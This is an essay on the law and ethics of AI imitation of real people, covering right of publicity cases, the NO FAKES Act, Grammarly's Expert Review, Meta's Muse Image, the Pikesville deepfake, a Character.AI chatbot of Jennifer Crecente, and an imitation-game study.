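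The modern right is more about getting paid than about being left alone, which is what Roberson wanted. In 1953 a federal appeals court ruled that baseball players could sell exclusive rights to their photographs, and Judge Jerome Frank called this a "right of publicity."

*Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) is the case closest to AI voice cloning. Ford's advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler for a television commercial. When she declined, it hired one of her former backup singers to imitate her. The agency had permission to use the song and did not copy a recording of Midler. A federal appeals court still let her sue, because Ford had deliberately imitated a distinctive, widely known voice to sell its cars. A jury later awarded her $400,000.

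An AI clone of a star's voice in a commercial would seem to fit the same pattern. The ruling also protects famous people more than others. An unknown singer could not have made Midler's claim, because listeners would not have recognized the singer's voice and Ford would have had no reason to copy it.

The U.S. Supreme Court's only decision on the right of publicity shows the economic reasoning behind it. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), a television station showed Hugo Zacchini's entire 15-second human cannonball act on the news. The justices ruled 5-4 that the First Amendment did not protect the station. People who can watch the entire act at home have less reason to buy a ticket, so the broadcast threatened Zacchini's living.

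This approach works best for people whose identity has commercial value. A California statute lets a person recover the profits from unauthorized commercial use of their identity, plus their actual losses or $750, whichever is greater. An actor can prove a large loss by citing the usual endorsement fee, but a school caretaker whose face appears in a local advertisement has no usual fee to cite, and a lawyer would cost far more than $750. Performers may also have a union contract. SAG-AFTRA's 2025 agreement for commercials requires written consent before an advertiser uses a digital replica, and it sets the fee at one and a half times the standard rate when the replica replaces in-person work.

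The right of publicity is much less useful against someone who isn't selling anything. A dental advertisement with a fake Tom Hanks, one of the examples in TheWrap's *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*, is a clear violation. Bryan Cranston would have a much weaker claim against a Sora user who made a clip of him for fun. He could argue that OpenAI was profiting from his likeness by offering the tool, but it is unclear whether a court would agree. Tennessee has a law against distributing technology whose primary purpose is to copy people's voices or likenesses without authorization, but that probably isn't the primary purpose of a general video generator.

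Courts can also stretch the right too far. In 1992 the court that had ruled for Midler let the game show host Vanna White sue Samsung over an advertisement showing a robot in a blonde wig beside a letter board, though nobody could have mistaken the robot for her. Judge Alex Kozinski warned that the right had grown too broad. His concern was reasonable, because most jokes about a celebrity remind people of her, and a right this broad would let her object to them.

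### The NO FAKES bill

The NO FAKES Act, a bill introduced in both chambers of Congress in May 2026, would give people a national right to control realistic computer-generated replicas of their voice and appearance, whether or not the replicas are used to sell anything. Everyone would have this right, "famous or not," according to Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice*. It could last up to 70 years after death, so it would cover fake videos of Robin Williams as well as Bryan Cranston. It would not cover a written apology in someone's name, because it protects only voices and appearances.

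The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act unanimously on June 18. Its supporters include SAG-AFTRA, the Motion Picture Association, Google and OpenAI. The bill exempts news reporting, parody and criticism, but three Republican senators raised free speech concerns, and Ted Cruz asked for better protection for political satire, according to Radio Ink's *Senate Panel Advances NO FAKES Act to Protect On-Air Voices* (2026).

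The bill then stalled. Around September 30, Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its sponsors, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. Cruz blocked the request, although he had voted for the bill in committee and said he still wanted it to pass, according to *A Property in His Face* by the pseudonymous writer Locke Step. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

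Cruz objected that the parody exception "leaves it to Big Tech to make the decision." Under the bill, a person who finds an unauthorized replica can demand that a platform remove it. Whoever posted it can reply that it was a parody, and the platform restores it if the complainant does not sue within 14 days. A platform that leaves an illegal replica online could owe up to $750,000 per work. Locke Step argues that platforms face no comparable penalty for removing a lawful joke, so they will remove almost anything someone complains about. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) also opposes the bill in *Tell Congress* as another layer of internet censorship that does not target the real privacy harms.

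The danger seems greatest for satire about politicians. A candidate would have a strong reason to complain about a joke posted just before an election, because two weeks offline would ruin it. An actor could misuse the complaint process too, but the public would usually lose less.

Sora's designers could not tell from a photograph whether a stranger had agreed to be imitated. The bill would partly solve this problem for private individuals, because they could tell the company themselves. Anyone making a replica would need permission beforehand, as under an opt-in rule. For the platform, the system would work more like an opt-out, because the person imitated would usually have to find the video and complain first. A celebrity can pay people to search for fakes, but a private individual may not know that a video is circulating in a group chat.

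## Semi-public people: an editing tool, an image generator and a school principal

In March 2026, Julia Angwin, a journalist who investigates how technology companies treat people's privacy, learned from another journalist's article that a writing tool had been selling editing advice under her name. She is a semi-public person, well known to people who follow her subject but not to most others.

### Advice under borrowed names

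The editing tool was Grammarly, which checks and corrects writing. About 40 million people use it every day, according to Observer's *As Superhuman Builds an Always-On A.I* (2026). In August 2025 its owner, now called Superhuman, introduced Expert Review, a feature for subscribers paying $12 a month.

*Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (Angwin, 2026), the complaint Angwin later filed, describes what subscribers saw. After someone uploaded a draft, Grammarly said it was "finding experts to review your piece" and then "Applying ideas from" particular people. Short comments appeared beside the text under the experts' names. One of Angwin's was "Lead with personal stake." Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as "inspired" by the expert, and a button that inserted sample text into the draft.

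AI generated all of this advice. The supposed experts, some of whom were dead, ranged from the novelist Stephen King to "more obscure academics," and Superhuman had apparently not asked any of them, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*.

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, was on the list too. In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, he described testing the feature on a colleague's draft about a protest at OpenAI. Under the name of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, it suggested opening with "a chant echoing off glass towers or chalk dust in the air." Newton thought the advice was bland and, because "no one is striving to write like Grammarly," needed a famous reporter's name to make it attractive.

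Superhuman denied misleading anyone. According to The Decoder, a vice president said the feature never claimed that the experts were directly involved. A disclaimer on a support page also said that naming them did not imply endorsement. But in Google Docs the suggestions looked like comments from real users, and a subscriber who read "finding experts to review your piece" had little reason to look for a disclaimer.

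Subscribers may have more easily mistaken the imitation for a real review when the expert was less famous. Few can have believed that Stephen King was reading their essays for $12 a month, but an academic is more believable because academics routinely review other people's drafts.

Wired and The Verge reported on the feature in early March 2026, and many of the people it named were furious. The podcaster Kara Swisher called the company's executives "rapacious information and identity thieves." Superhuman first offered to let experts opt out by email. This was hard to use because people had no way to check whether the company was using their names, as a reader commenting on Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* pointed out. Users also could not request a particular expert. According to Language Log, Kaitlyn Tiffany, an Atlantic writer whom The Verge had found in the feature,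 pasted in article after article of her own, but her name never came up.

Superhuman soon gave up on the opt-out and shut the feature down on March 11, as SiliconANGLE's *Grammarly shuts down ‘Expert Review’ after pushback from the real experts* (2026) reported. Angwin sued the same day. According to Futurism, a Superhuman product director told Wired that the company had "clearly missed the mark" and was sorry.

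### Angwin's lawsuit

Angwin filed her case in federal court in New York on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review used without consent. She estimates there are at least hundreds of them. She relies on the right of publicity under New York and California law.

Defamation law would have been a poor fit for her case, because bland advice about opening paragraphs is hard to call defamatory and a court might have treated her, a prominent journalist, as a public figure who had to prove actual malice. New York's publicity statute protects "any living person" whose name a company uses for trade without written consent. It covers names, which the NO FAKES bill does not, as well as faces and voices.

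Angwin says she lost control over her name and wasn't paid for its use. She also argues that someone who got a bad grade after following the advice might blame her, though she gives no example. The advice seems to have been poor. According to Legal Reader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over "Expert Review" AI Feature*, she said the edits under her name were "making the sentences worse, more complex."

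One sample sentence was a question about whether Meta was "quietly leveraging this intimate information" to target ads. Adding it to an article would hint at wrongdoing without any reporting to support it, which is a serious thing to recommend in an investigative journalist's name. Angwin wrote in her newsletter that making up lies for a news article was deception rather than editing.

Mehrotra, Superhuman's chief executive, said that the legal claims were "without merit." Two other cases suggest that courts may take such claims seriously. In one, two voice actors sued an AI company in the same federal court, saying it had cloned and sold their voices (Oetken, 2025, *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*). In July 2025, the judge let their right of publicity claims go ahead but dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025). The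 actors used their voices for work but, unlike Bette Midler, were not famous for them.

In the other case, the website Academia used a professor's name in emails promoting a paid service. The emails told users that he had mentioned their work and invited them to pay to see the mention. Academia argued that Section 230, the liability shield for websites, covered the emails. The court disagreed because Academia had built the professor's name into its own advertising, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *TOS Formation Fails, and So Does Section 230* (2026). The emails were presumably accurate about whom the professor had cited, whereas Grammarly credited Angwin with advice she never gave.

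Both rulings only let the cases continue. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists John G. Koeltl as the judge in Angwin's suit, and he does not appear to have ruled on it yet. Mehrotra has since admitted that Expert Review "was not a good feature," according to TechRadar's *‘The feature was not a good feature’*. He still defends the idea of an AI that edits as a user's professor or a leading expert would, and has promised experts control over whether and how it represents them.

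### Using someone's work and speaking for them

In an interview with The Verge, Mehrotra argued that people should get credit when their work is used. "That would be the nice contract," he said, as The Present Age's *Sloppelgängers* reported. A writer who borrows a technique from Carreyrou's book does owe him credit. But Carreyrou had never seen the draft about the OpenAI protest, so Grammarly put his name on a judgment he had not made.

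Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *His Name, Their Judgment*, examined a case in which such judgments could affect someone's whole career. Zhang Xuefeng was a well-known Chinese adviser who helped families choose universities and degree subjects. After he died on March 24, 2026, independent developers used his books, interviews and speeches to write instructions for making AI models answer as he might have.

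Shi and DiFranzo collected posts about these personas from Xiaohongshu (RedNote), a Chinese social media platform. They ran six searches and kept the first 100 results from each, which gave them 472 different posts by September 6. Of these, 115 were directly about Zhang personas, and they analyzed those posts along with 917 comments on them. They looked for recurring themes rather than counting opinions, so their work shows what people disagreed about but not how many took each side. The researcher who interpreted the posts had helped relatives set up a Zhang persona and found it hard to tell whether its recommendations were sound.

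One commenter asked how the persona differed from a person who studied Zhang's books and then advised others. Most advisers did learn from somebody, but a student of Zhang's gives advice under their own name and takes the blame if it is bad. Another commenter worried that people would accept statements Zhang would never have made.

Admissions rules and job prospects also change every year. A third commenter observed that even when Zhang was alive, he would have lost his value to the public if he had repeated last year's advice. His old advice therefore becomes less useful over time, and any new advice has to come from someone else. The developer of one persona proposed collecting other people's experiences, rewriting them in Zhang's style and training the model on the result. Families would then be following strangers' opinions because they trusted Zhang.

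Supporters of the personas replied that many families could not afford professional help. Admissions packages associated with Zhang's service had cost 11,999 yuan or more, while some of the personas were free. In one post, a student's older sibling described using a persona with purchased admissions records to find degree programs the family had not considered. The persona provided general rules, such as weighing tuition against the job prospects of ordinary graduates. The sibling had to check the extracted data for errors, and the student made the final choice.

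An AI could have applied those rules, and credited them to Zhang, without pretending to be him. Speaking as Zhang mainly adds his authority to the advice, and nobody may be willing to take responsibility for that advice. One seller promised parents an individual consultation with Zhang at home, but stated in the same advertisement that it provided only installation.

The same distinction could guide a writing tool. A commenter on Language Log suggested that a company could legally sell software that applies the rules in Strunk and White's style guide without paying their heirs. Anyone can check the software's advice against the book. Similarly, Grammarly could have quoted a passage from Carreyrou's book and explained how it worked, without putting his name on the comment about the user's draft.

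Published articles reveal little about how a journalist edits, because readers never see the drafts or the editor's notes. PC Gamer's *First Grammarly cloned me without permission* describes a suggestion "inspired by" Sean Hollister, an editor at The Verge, to add context that was already elsewhere in the article being edited.

Newton conceded that ordinary chatbots do something similar. Anyone can ask one to "edit this the way Casey Newton would," and it will do so without his permission or any payment to him. He considered Expert Review worse because Superhuman chose the names and sold access to the results, but he found the difference "narrower than I'd like it to be." Another difference is that a user who types this request knows Newton is not involved. A chatbot can still be more careful by describing habits visible in his columns and offering its edits as its own.

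### Meta's Muse Image

Expert Review imitated people who had published something or made a name in their field. On July 7, 2026, Meta released a feature that could depict any adult with a public Instagram account. Users of its new image generator, Muse Image, could tag the account to put that person into a picture.

Until then, a user who wanted a picture of an obscure person usually had to find and upload a photograph. Now the photographs came from the person's account, so anyone with the username could make a picture, as the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Ex-Muse Me?* (2026) explained.

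Meta included people by default and did not notify them when someone used their likeness, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*. To opt out without making their account private, people had to find the "Sharing and reuse" page in Instagram's settings and turn off one switch for posts and another for short videos, Common Dreams reported, quoting Wired. Opting out would not remove images that others had already made, said Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group.

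Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. J.B. Branch, who directs its work on federal AI policy, said people should not wake up to find that their face had become "raw material for someone else's AI experiment." The talent agency CAA demanded "clear, documented consent." The actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged all Instagram users, including nonmembers, to opt out.

Meta replied that Muse Image had protections against "violent, sexual, or defamatory imagery of real people." If those protections worked, they would prevent some of the worst pictures, but they limit only what a picture shows. They don't address the critics' objection that nobody had asked the person in the picture for permission.

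Meta withdrew the feature on July 10, three days after the launch. According to FOX 5 DC's *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI photo feature after social media backlash*, the company said it had wanted to offer a creative tool and "give people control" over the use of their public content, but that the feature had "missed the mark." That control was of little use to people who had never heard of the setting.

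Meta withdrew only the option to tag accounts. It did not promise to stop using public posts for other AI purposes (Business Standard, *What was Meta's Muse AI, the feature pulled days after its launch?*). According to The Decoder's *Meta kills Muse Image feature that let anyone generate AI photos*, stricter data protection rules would probably have stopped the feature in Europe anyway.

### A public account does not make a public figure

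An Instagram account is public if anyone can see it, but defamation law treats a person as a public figure only if they are generally famous or have chosen a role in a public controversy. A baker who posts pictures of her cakes to 150 followers on a public account meets neither condition.

Justice Powell's reasons in *Gertz* for protecting public figures less do not fit the baker either. People who post cakes invite comments on the cakes, but they have not accepted the scrutiny that comes with public life. Her account would not help her correct a fake, because Meta would not have told her that the fake existed or who had seen it.

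The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view of a scientist in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979). Ronald Hutchinson studied aggression in animals, and a senator mocked his government-funded research as a waste of money. The justices held that Hutchinson was not a public figure, because his papers reached only a few specialists and he had gained access to the press only through the senator's attack. They added that people accused of defamation cannot create their own defense by making their target well known. If a fake picture of the baker went viral, whoever made it could not use her new fame as an excuse.

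Some people cannot easily make their accounts private. The baker may depend on hers to find customers, as tattoo artists and local musicians often do. If being visible online counted as agreeing to be imitated, they would have to choose between their income and control over how their faces are used.

Being a public figure affects what someone has to prove when they sue over a damaging falsehood, but it doesn't give others permission to use that person's face or name. Angwin might well be a public figure in a dispute about Meta's privacy practices. On her reading of New York law, Grammarly would still have needed her written consent to sell advice under her name.

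### The Pikesville recording

Superhuman and Meta imitated people to sell or promote a product. Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, seems to have been imitated because of a personal grudge. On January 17, 2024, four days before the Biden robocall, a recording began to spread of a voice like his complaining about Black students' test-taking abilities and making antisemitic remarks.

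Police said that the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, had made the recording with AI. *Baltimore teacher accused of using AI to create fake, racist recording* (Yang, 2024) reports that Eiswert had been investigating whether Darien mishandled school funds. Michigan Public reported that Darien had allegedly used the school district's network to access OpenAI's tools and Microsoft's Bing Chat. OpenAI did not offer the public a voice-cloning tool at the time, so this access probably does not explain how he copied the voice.

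According to *‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025), an Instagram crime account with 261,000 followers helped spread the clip. Price (2024) reported that outraged callers flooded the school. Eiswert received threats, and police watched over his home. He had to leave the school temporarily, according to GZERO Media.

Education Week (2024) reported that people at the school disagreed about whether the recording was real. It was hard to check because it supposedly captured something Eiswert had said in private. Voters who heard the fake Biden message could compare it with his campaign's public statements, but nobody keeps a public record of a principal's private conversations. A principal who had really made the remarks would probably deny them too. The students and staff knew Eiswert's voice well enough to recognize it, which made the fake more convincing.

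Investigators linked the home of Darien's grandmother in Los Angeles to the email used to send the audio file, according to Caplin News. Outside experts who analyzed the recording found signs of manipulation. On April 25 the county's police chief announced "conclusive evidence that the recording was not authentic," and officers arrested Darien. Eiswert had waited more than three months for that announcement, while the White House had disowned the Biden robocall within a day.

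Police charged Darien with disrupting school activities, retaliation, stalking and theft, according to Lapin (2024), in *Former Pikesville High Employee Arrested for Trying to Frame Principal*. In April 2025 he entered an Alford plea to one misdemeanor, disrupting school operations. He did not admit guilt but accepted that prosecutors had enough evidence to convict him, as Newsday explained. Prosecutors dropped the other charges as part of the deal. They asked for six months in jail, but the judge gave him four because he had apologized, according to KVIA.

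The conviction was therefore for what the recording did to the school. The FCC had similarly fined Steve Kramer for falsifying a phone number rather than for using Biden's voice. A law like New Hampshire's House Bill 1432, which covers deepfakes made to harm any identifiable person they depict, would have fit the wrong done to Eiswert much better.

Eiswert could also have considered suing for defamation. American courts disagree about whether a school principal is a public official, who would have to prove actual malice. This disagreement should matter little in a suit against whoever faked the recording, but it could matter more in a suit against someone who only shared it.

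### Easy to copy and slow to answer

Semi-public people leave enough material for an AI to imitate them. Journalists and academics publish work, and a principal makes announcements and speaks at meetings that anyone can record. An AI can often copy their style or voice from this material, but the material is much less useful for working out what they would think about something new. Few people outside their field know them well enough to notice when an imitation gets their views wrong.

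Semi-public people also tend to depend on one audience. A film star can lose some fans over a fake and still find work. Eiswert needed the trust of the families at one school, and it would not have helped him much if people elsewhere had known the recording was fake. Angwin is paid for her judgment about what the evidence supports, and sloppy advice under her name could make editors and readers trust that judgment less.

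Suing to defend that trust can cost more than a court is likely to award. Angwin argues in her complaint that most of the people in Expert Review could not justify suing individually, or even find a lawyer to take the case. After Grammarly used a PC Gamer journalist's name without paying him, another AI company offered him $2,000 for permission to clone him, a sum that would hardly justify a lawsuit.

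Angwin had advantages most of the others lacked. She already knew her lawyer, who had brought civil rights cases based on her reporting, and she explained her lawsuit in the *New York Times*. She sued on behalf of everyone on Grammarly's list, so an obscure academic on it may benefit. Instagram's less famous users also benefited when a Hollywood agency and an actors' union complained to Meta.

Both companies withdrew their features within days of the public outcry, because the features had imitated influential people along with everyone else. The Pikesville recording imitated only Eiswert, so nobody more powerful had a personal reason to fight it.

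## Private individuals: the Jennifer Ann Crecente chatbot and imitation from private messages

Drew Crecente found out that a stranger had made a chatbot of his daughter only because he had a Google alert for her name, whereas Eric Eiswert learned about the fake recording of his voice because his whole school heard it. Jennifer Ann Crecente was an 18-year-old high school student in Austin, Texas, when her ex-boyfriend murdered her in February 2006. Her father has since run a nonprofit in her name that works to prevent teen dating violence.

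### A stranger's chatbot

The alert, which arrived early on October 2, 2024, led Crecente to Character.AI, a website where users create and share chatbots of real or fictional characters. The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024) reports that the profile he found there displayed Jennifer's full name and yearbook photo above a button for starting a chat. It described her as a "video game journalist and expert in technology, pop culture and journalism."

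She had been none of those things. Her uncle, Brian Crecente, had founded the video game news site Kotaku, and her father suspected that an AI had written the biography and confused her with him. A counter on the page showed at least 69 chats, according to Business Insider's *An AI chatbot of a girl murdered in 2006 was created* (2024).

Crecente did not talk to the chatbot, and he did not recognize its creator's username. He used Character.AI's support form to ask the company to delete the chatbot, keep its records of who had uploaded it, and prevent anyone from making another. He got an automatic reply with a case number. Brian complained on X, where he had almost 31,000 followers, and Character.AI replied there an hour and a half later that it had removed the chatbot for breaking its impersonation policy.

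Drew told Business Insider that the company had still not replied to him. He was angry on behalf of people who "might not have a brother who has a background as a journalist." Without such a brother, he might have waited much longer. The Verge's *The problem with custom AI chatbots* (2024) quotes a Wired report that Character.AI could take a week to investigate and remove a chatbot that broke its rules.

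Vincent Conitzer, an AI ethics researcher at Oxford, told Business Insider that the chatbot was "not quite impersonation," because visitors could see they were talking to an AI, but that it wasn't parody either. Disclosing the AI protected visitors, but neither that nor a corrected biography would have satisfied Jennifer's father, who objected to a company hosting, and perhaps making money from, a chatbot of his murdered daughter.

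Crecente said he was considering legal action, but his options were poor. American courts generally do not let relatives sue over libels of the dead, and calling a teenager a video game journalist would be very unlikely to count as libel. Texas gives heirs control over a dead person's name and photograph, but only if that person's identity had commercial value at death or gained it later. Character.AI could also have argued that Section 230 protected it from liability for a profile uploaded by a user. That argument is weaker for the chatbot's replies, since the company's own model generated them.

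### Character.AI's rule and later cases

Character.AI already banned impersonation in 2024 and told reporters that it used blocklists to prevent it, but users had still made chatbots of Elon Musk. Like ElevenLabs with its no-go voices, Character.AI could not list every private person, so for most people enforcement depended on someone noticing the chatbot and complaining. Jen Caltrider, a privacy researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, told The Washington Post that it was "not right" to ban something and then leave it online until a person it had hurt reported it.

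Later that month the *Daily Telegraph* found Character.AI chatbots imitating Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British teenagers whose deaths had been widely covered in the news. In March 2025, lawyers for Megan Garcia, who was suing Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide, found chatbots imitating him on the same site.

Reporters knew these names, and the families or their lawyers were paying attention. A chatbot of a living classmate, listed under a first name or kept private, would be much harder to find. We can therefore infer little from the known cases about how often people make chatbots of someone who has never been in the news.

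Under Character.AI's guidelines, users must not "impersonate public figures or private individuals" or use anyone's name, likeness or persona "without permission or outside of permissible contexts." ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, recorded this wording in May 2026 on its page *Impersonation Prohibition* and noted that the guidelines never define "permissible contexts." It found the same text in October.

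The written rules give a senator and a school caretaker the same protection. JanitorAI, a rival platform, instead allows characters based on widely recognized celebrities but bans those based on real private individuals. It also bans characters based on influencers and streamers, however many followers they have.

### Imitating someone the model has never heard of

A model's training data contains little or nothing about most private people, so the model has to invent a person or work from what the user supplies. The false biography of Jennifer seems to have been invented.

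The simplest way for a user to supply material is to paste old messages into the chat. If there are too many, software can use retrieval, which searches the messages before each reply and gives the model only the passages that seem relevant. A more technical user can also fine-tune a model, training it further on the messages so that it picks up the person's habits. Other tools can copy a person's voice from a recording or their appearance from a photograph.

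Whichever method the user chooses, the user selects the material the model gets. If someone leaves out all the kind messages a former partner sent, the model has no other evidence to correct the one-sided portrayal.

The Personal Imitation Game, the experiment by Wellyanto and colleagues, used the lead author's message archive to imitate him. He collected 434,085 messages from 4,637 conversations between 2013 and 2024, then added a 2,400-word autobiography, the results of a personality test and a description of his writing style. Before each reply, the system retrieved the 50 most relevant passages from the archive and gave them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro along with the other material. The system needed no fine-tuning, and each reply cost about four cents.

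In the game, a judge chats by text for up to ten minutes with two players who both claim to be the same person. They discuss an imaginary problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and the judge then decides which player is the real one. The judge may not quiz the players about shared memories.

The researchers first tested groups of people who knew each other well, with no AI involved. Judges chose correctly in 17 of 30 rounds, little better than guessing. The researchers then recruited 20 of the author's friends and colleagues without telling them that one player would be an AI. The system played against a human friend and also against the author. When it played against the author, judges picked him in 13 of 20 rounds. Twenty rounds are too few to show that he was more convincing than the system. Afterward, only 6 of the 20 participants said they had suspected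 an AI.

The judges' comments are more informative than the scores. The system overused emojis and wrote "let's gooooo" early in a conversation, whereas the author tended to write it at the end. It ignored an insult that a friend thought the author would have answered. When the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and one judge had been to a bachelor party, the system missed the reference. The instruction to stay on topic may explain some of this.

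So the system was better at copying how the author wrote than at reacting as he would have. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite Peng and colleagues, who built AI versions of people from more than 500 survey answers each. The AI versions' answers to new questions correlated only weakly with the real people's answers, at 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match.

A convincing style can still fool people, especially those who don't know the person. Another study that Wellyanto and colleagues discuss found that current imitation methods failed to fool acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Only a few dozen people might know a private individual well enough to spot a fake message, and whoever sends it can avoid them by writing to a landlord or a new employer.

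The choice of messages also affected the imitation. An early version of the system that used only the author's family messages on WhatsApp was polite and reserved, while one that used only his Tinder messages was aggressively flirty. Both drew on messages he had written, but neither would have given a stranger a fair idea of him.

### The other people in the archive

The author's archive included conversations with 2,949 other people, who had written most of the messages. He removed names and filtered out sensitive conversations, and the team deleted the processed messages when the study ended. A researcher also watched every game in case the system revealed something about one of the author's contacts.

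Tinder and Hinge had given him only the messages he had sent. That restriction protects the people he wrote to, and nobody has to judge how well known they are. But most of his archive came from services that supplied both sides of the conversation.

In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. People who have written to that user receive no notice and cannot opt out. Wellyanto and colleagues apply the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of "contextual integrity," which holds that sharing information in one setting does not mean agreeing to its use in another. Someone who confides in a partner has not agreed to let an AI company process the message, much less to let a chatbot use it to learn to write like them.

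European data protection law generally doesn't apply to what people do with their own correspondence for purely personal purposes. This exemption doesn't mean that everyone in the correspondence has consented to that use.

Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that messaging services should handle consent, because they can notify the other person and let them refuse for a particular conversation or withdraw permission later. This could work for new messages but would be much harder for a ten-year-old archive, in which some people have changed their numbers or died. It also would not stop a user from exporting a local copy or taking screenshots.

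The company that receives the messages may later sell them. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and 42 state attorneys general have tried to block the sale of its platform and the chats of more than 21 million users, according to UNIAN's *Збанкрутілий ШІ-стартап виставив на торги особисті чати 21 млн користувачів*. The only known bidder would be allowed to resell the chats and ignore requests to delete them. If a user pasted a former partner's messages into a Character.AI chat, those messages could be part of the sale, and the former partner would have no reason to know.

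### Replying as a former partner

Suppose a user uploads three years of text messages with a former partner, Dana, and asks a chatbot to reply as her. The archive contains what Dana wrote to one person, mostly while they were a couple. It leaves out what she told her friends about the relationship and anything she has thought since it ended. The chatbot can only guess at those things, though its guesses may sound very much like her.

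The user might want to practice asking Dana to repay a loan. This doesn't deceive anyone else, and invented words that stay in the chat won't damage her reputation. But if the imitation says she never meant to repay the money, the user may start to believe it, even though it is only a guess. The chatbot can reduce this risk by offering several ways Dana might respond and saying that it doesn't know which is likely.

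Dana has not consented and might refuse if asked. But people have long practiced difficult conversations with a friend playing the other person, and if Dana was abusive, requiring her consent would let her interfere with the user's preparations for confronting her. Using her messages is harder to justify, because a friend or a chatbot could play her after a two-minute description. Rehearsal is also no longer justified if Dana has cut off contact and the user is practicing ways to get around that, since the chatbot would then be helping with harassment.

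If Dana has died, the user may be grieving and want to hear from her again. After his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, died, Joshua Barbeau gave a service called Project December a few of her old messages and a description of her, then talked to the resulting chatbot for hours. According to Nieman Storyboard, which published an annotated version of Jason Fagone's article about him, he was confiding in it within 15 minutes and eventually broke down in tears. When he told it that he had fallen asleep at the computer, it replied that it had been sleeping too.

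That invented reply was harmless, and he joked about ghosts needing sleep. But a chatbot would invent an answer just as easily if a user asked whether a dead partner had forgiven them. The duty not to make up damaging words therefore mainly protects the grieving person here, along with others who loved her.

The dead can't consent, and their relatives may disagree about what the dead person would have wanted. Dana's parents might be as upset as Drew Crecente was. But a private conversation affects them much less than a public profile that any stranger can use, so they have a weaker claim to stop the conversation.

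The same request is more troubling if Dana is alive and ended the relationship. Even if she never finds out, her interest in consent is much stronger here than in a single rehearsal, because the user is turning her private messages into an ongoing substitute for intimacy she has refused. The chatbot could talk with the user about the breakup without speaking as Dana. If the user wanted sexual messages in her voice, the duty not to sexualize her would apply even if nobody else saw them.

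Suppose the user asks for a message in which Dana admits to stealing from a mutual friend, then sends that friend a screenshot. The message deceives the friend with a damaging confession that Dana never made, and it could also be part of a harassment campaign. Dana has not consented, and the chatbot's label disappears when the user copies the text.

A closer imitation makes a forged message more damaging. Dana's usual typos and pet phrases would make the message believable, though they would be useless for rehearsing a conversation about a loan. The friend also has less reason to be suspicious than the judges in the Personal Imitation Game, who knew that one player was pretending.

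The chatbot cannot see what the user does with its replies, and text written for a rehearsal can end up in a screenshot. But it can make its replies harder to misuse by describing what Dana might say instead of writing in her voice. "She might say she needs more time" helps the user prepare for a conversation without producing a message that could be passed off as hers. The chatbot can also decline to write confessions, to copy Dana's spelling mistakes, or to lay out the text like a messaging app with times and read receipts.

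None of this requires the chatbot to know who Dana is. The warning sign is that someone has uploaded both sides of a private conversation and wants the chatbot to write as the other person.

### Washington's law and the price of a name

Some right of publicity laws protect only people whose identity has market value. Indiana's law covers people living or dead, but only if their name, voice, image or another listed trait has commercial value. A court would struggle to find commercial value in any of Dana's traits.

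Washington State has protected "every individual or personality" since 1998, whether or not their identity is worth money. In June 2026 an amendment extended this protection to deepfakes, which Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5886* (2026) calls "forged digital likenesses." These are digitally made or altered images or audio recordings of an identifiable person that meet three conditions:

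- They are indistinguishable from genuine ones.
- They misrepresent the person's appearance, speech or conduct.
- They are likely to deceive a reasonable person into thinking they are genuine.

Someone who breaks the law faces a $3,000 civil penalty and must pay the victim for actual losses, plus any remaining profits from the violation. Victims of a forged digital likeness can also recover noneconomic damages, such as for humiliation, even if the violator made no money. This helps private people most, since they rarely have lost endorsement fees to claim.

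But the law applies only to the use of someone's identity on goods, in advertising or in fundraising. It would cover a gym that advertised with a fake video of one of its members, or a charity appeal in the cloned voice of a sick child, but not a fake voice message from Dana that the user sent to her friends. The new category of "forged digital likeness" also excludes text, so it would not include even a perfect copy of her writing. Denmark's bill against sharing realistic deepfakes without consent has no such commercial limit, but it also covers only faces and voices.

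The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz reads Washington's law much more broadly, arguing in an analysis on Mondaq that it "squarely reaches non-commercial speech." The law does apply to nonprofits, but only when they use the likeness in one of those three ways. Dana might get more help from a separate criminal law, the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1205* (2025), which prohibits knowingly distributing a forged digital likeness.

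Washington also protects famous people for longer after death. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Personality Rights*, the chapter that the 2026 law amended, the rights last 75 years after death for people whose identity had commercial value but only 10 years for everyone else. The amendment left this difference in place. A pop star who died on the same day as Jennifer Crecente would be covered until 2081. If the law had applied to Crecente, her family's rights would have ended in February 2016, more than eight years before the chatbot appeared.

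One of the amendment's two main constitutional problems concerns free speech. The older law exempts news, films, satire and other uses of someone's name, voice, photograph or likeness, but legislators did not extend the exemptions to forged digital likenesses. Kalinowski, Bayard and Vallens (2026), in *Washington Becomes the Latest State to Expand Right of Publicity Protections*, expect courts to apply the exemptions anyway, and think the law would raise serious constitutional concerns if courts did not. It is also unclear whether a disclaimer would make a deepfake legal, or what it would have to look like.

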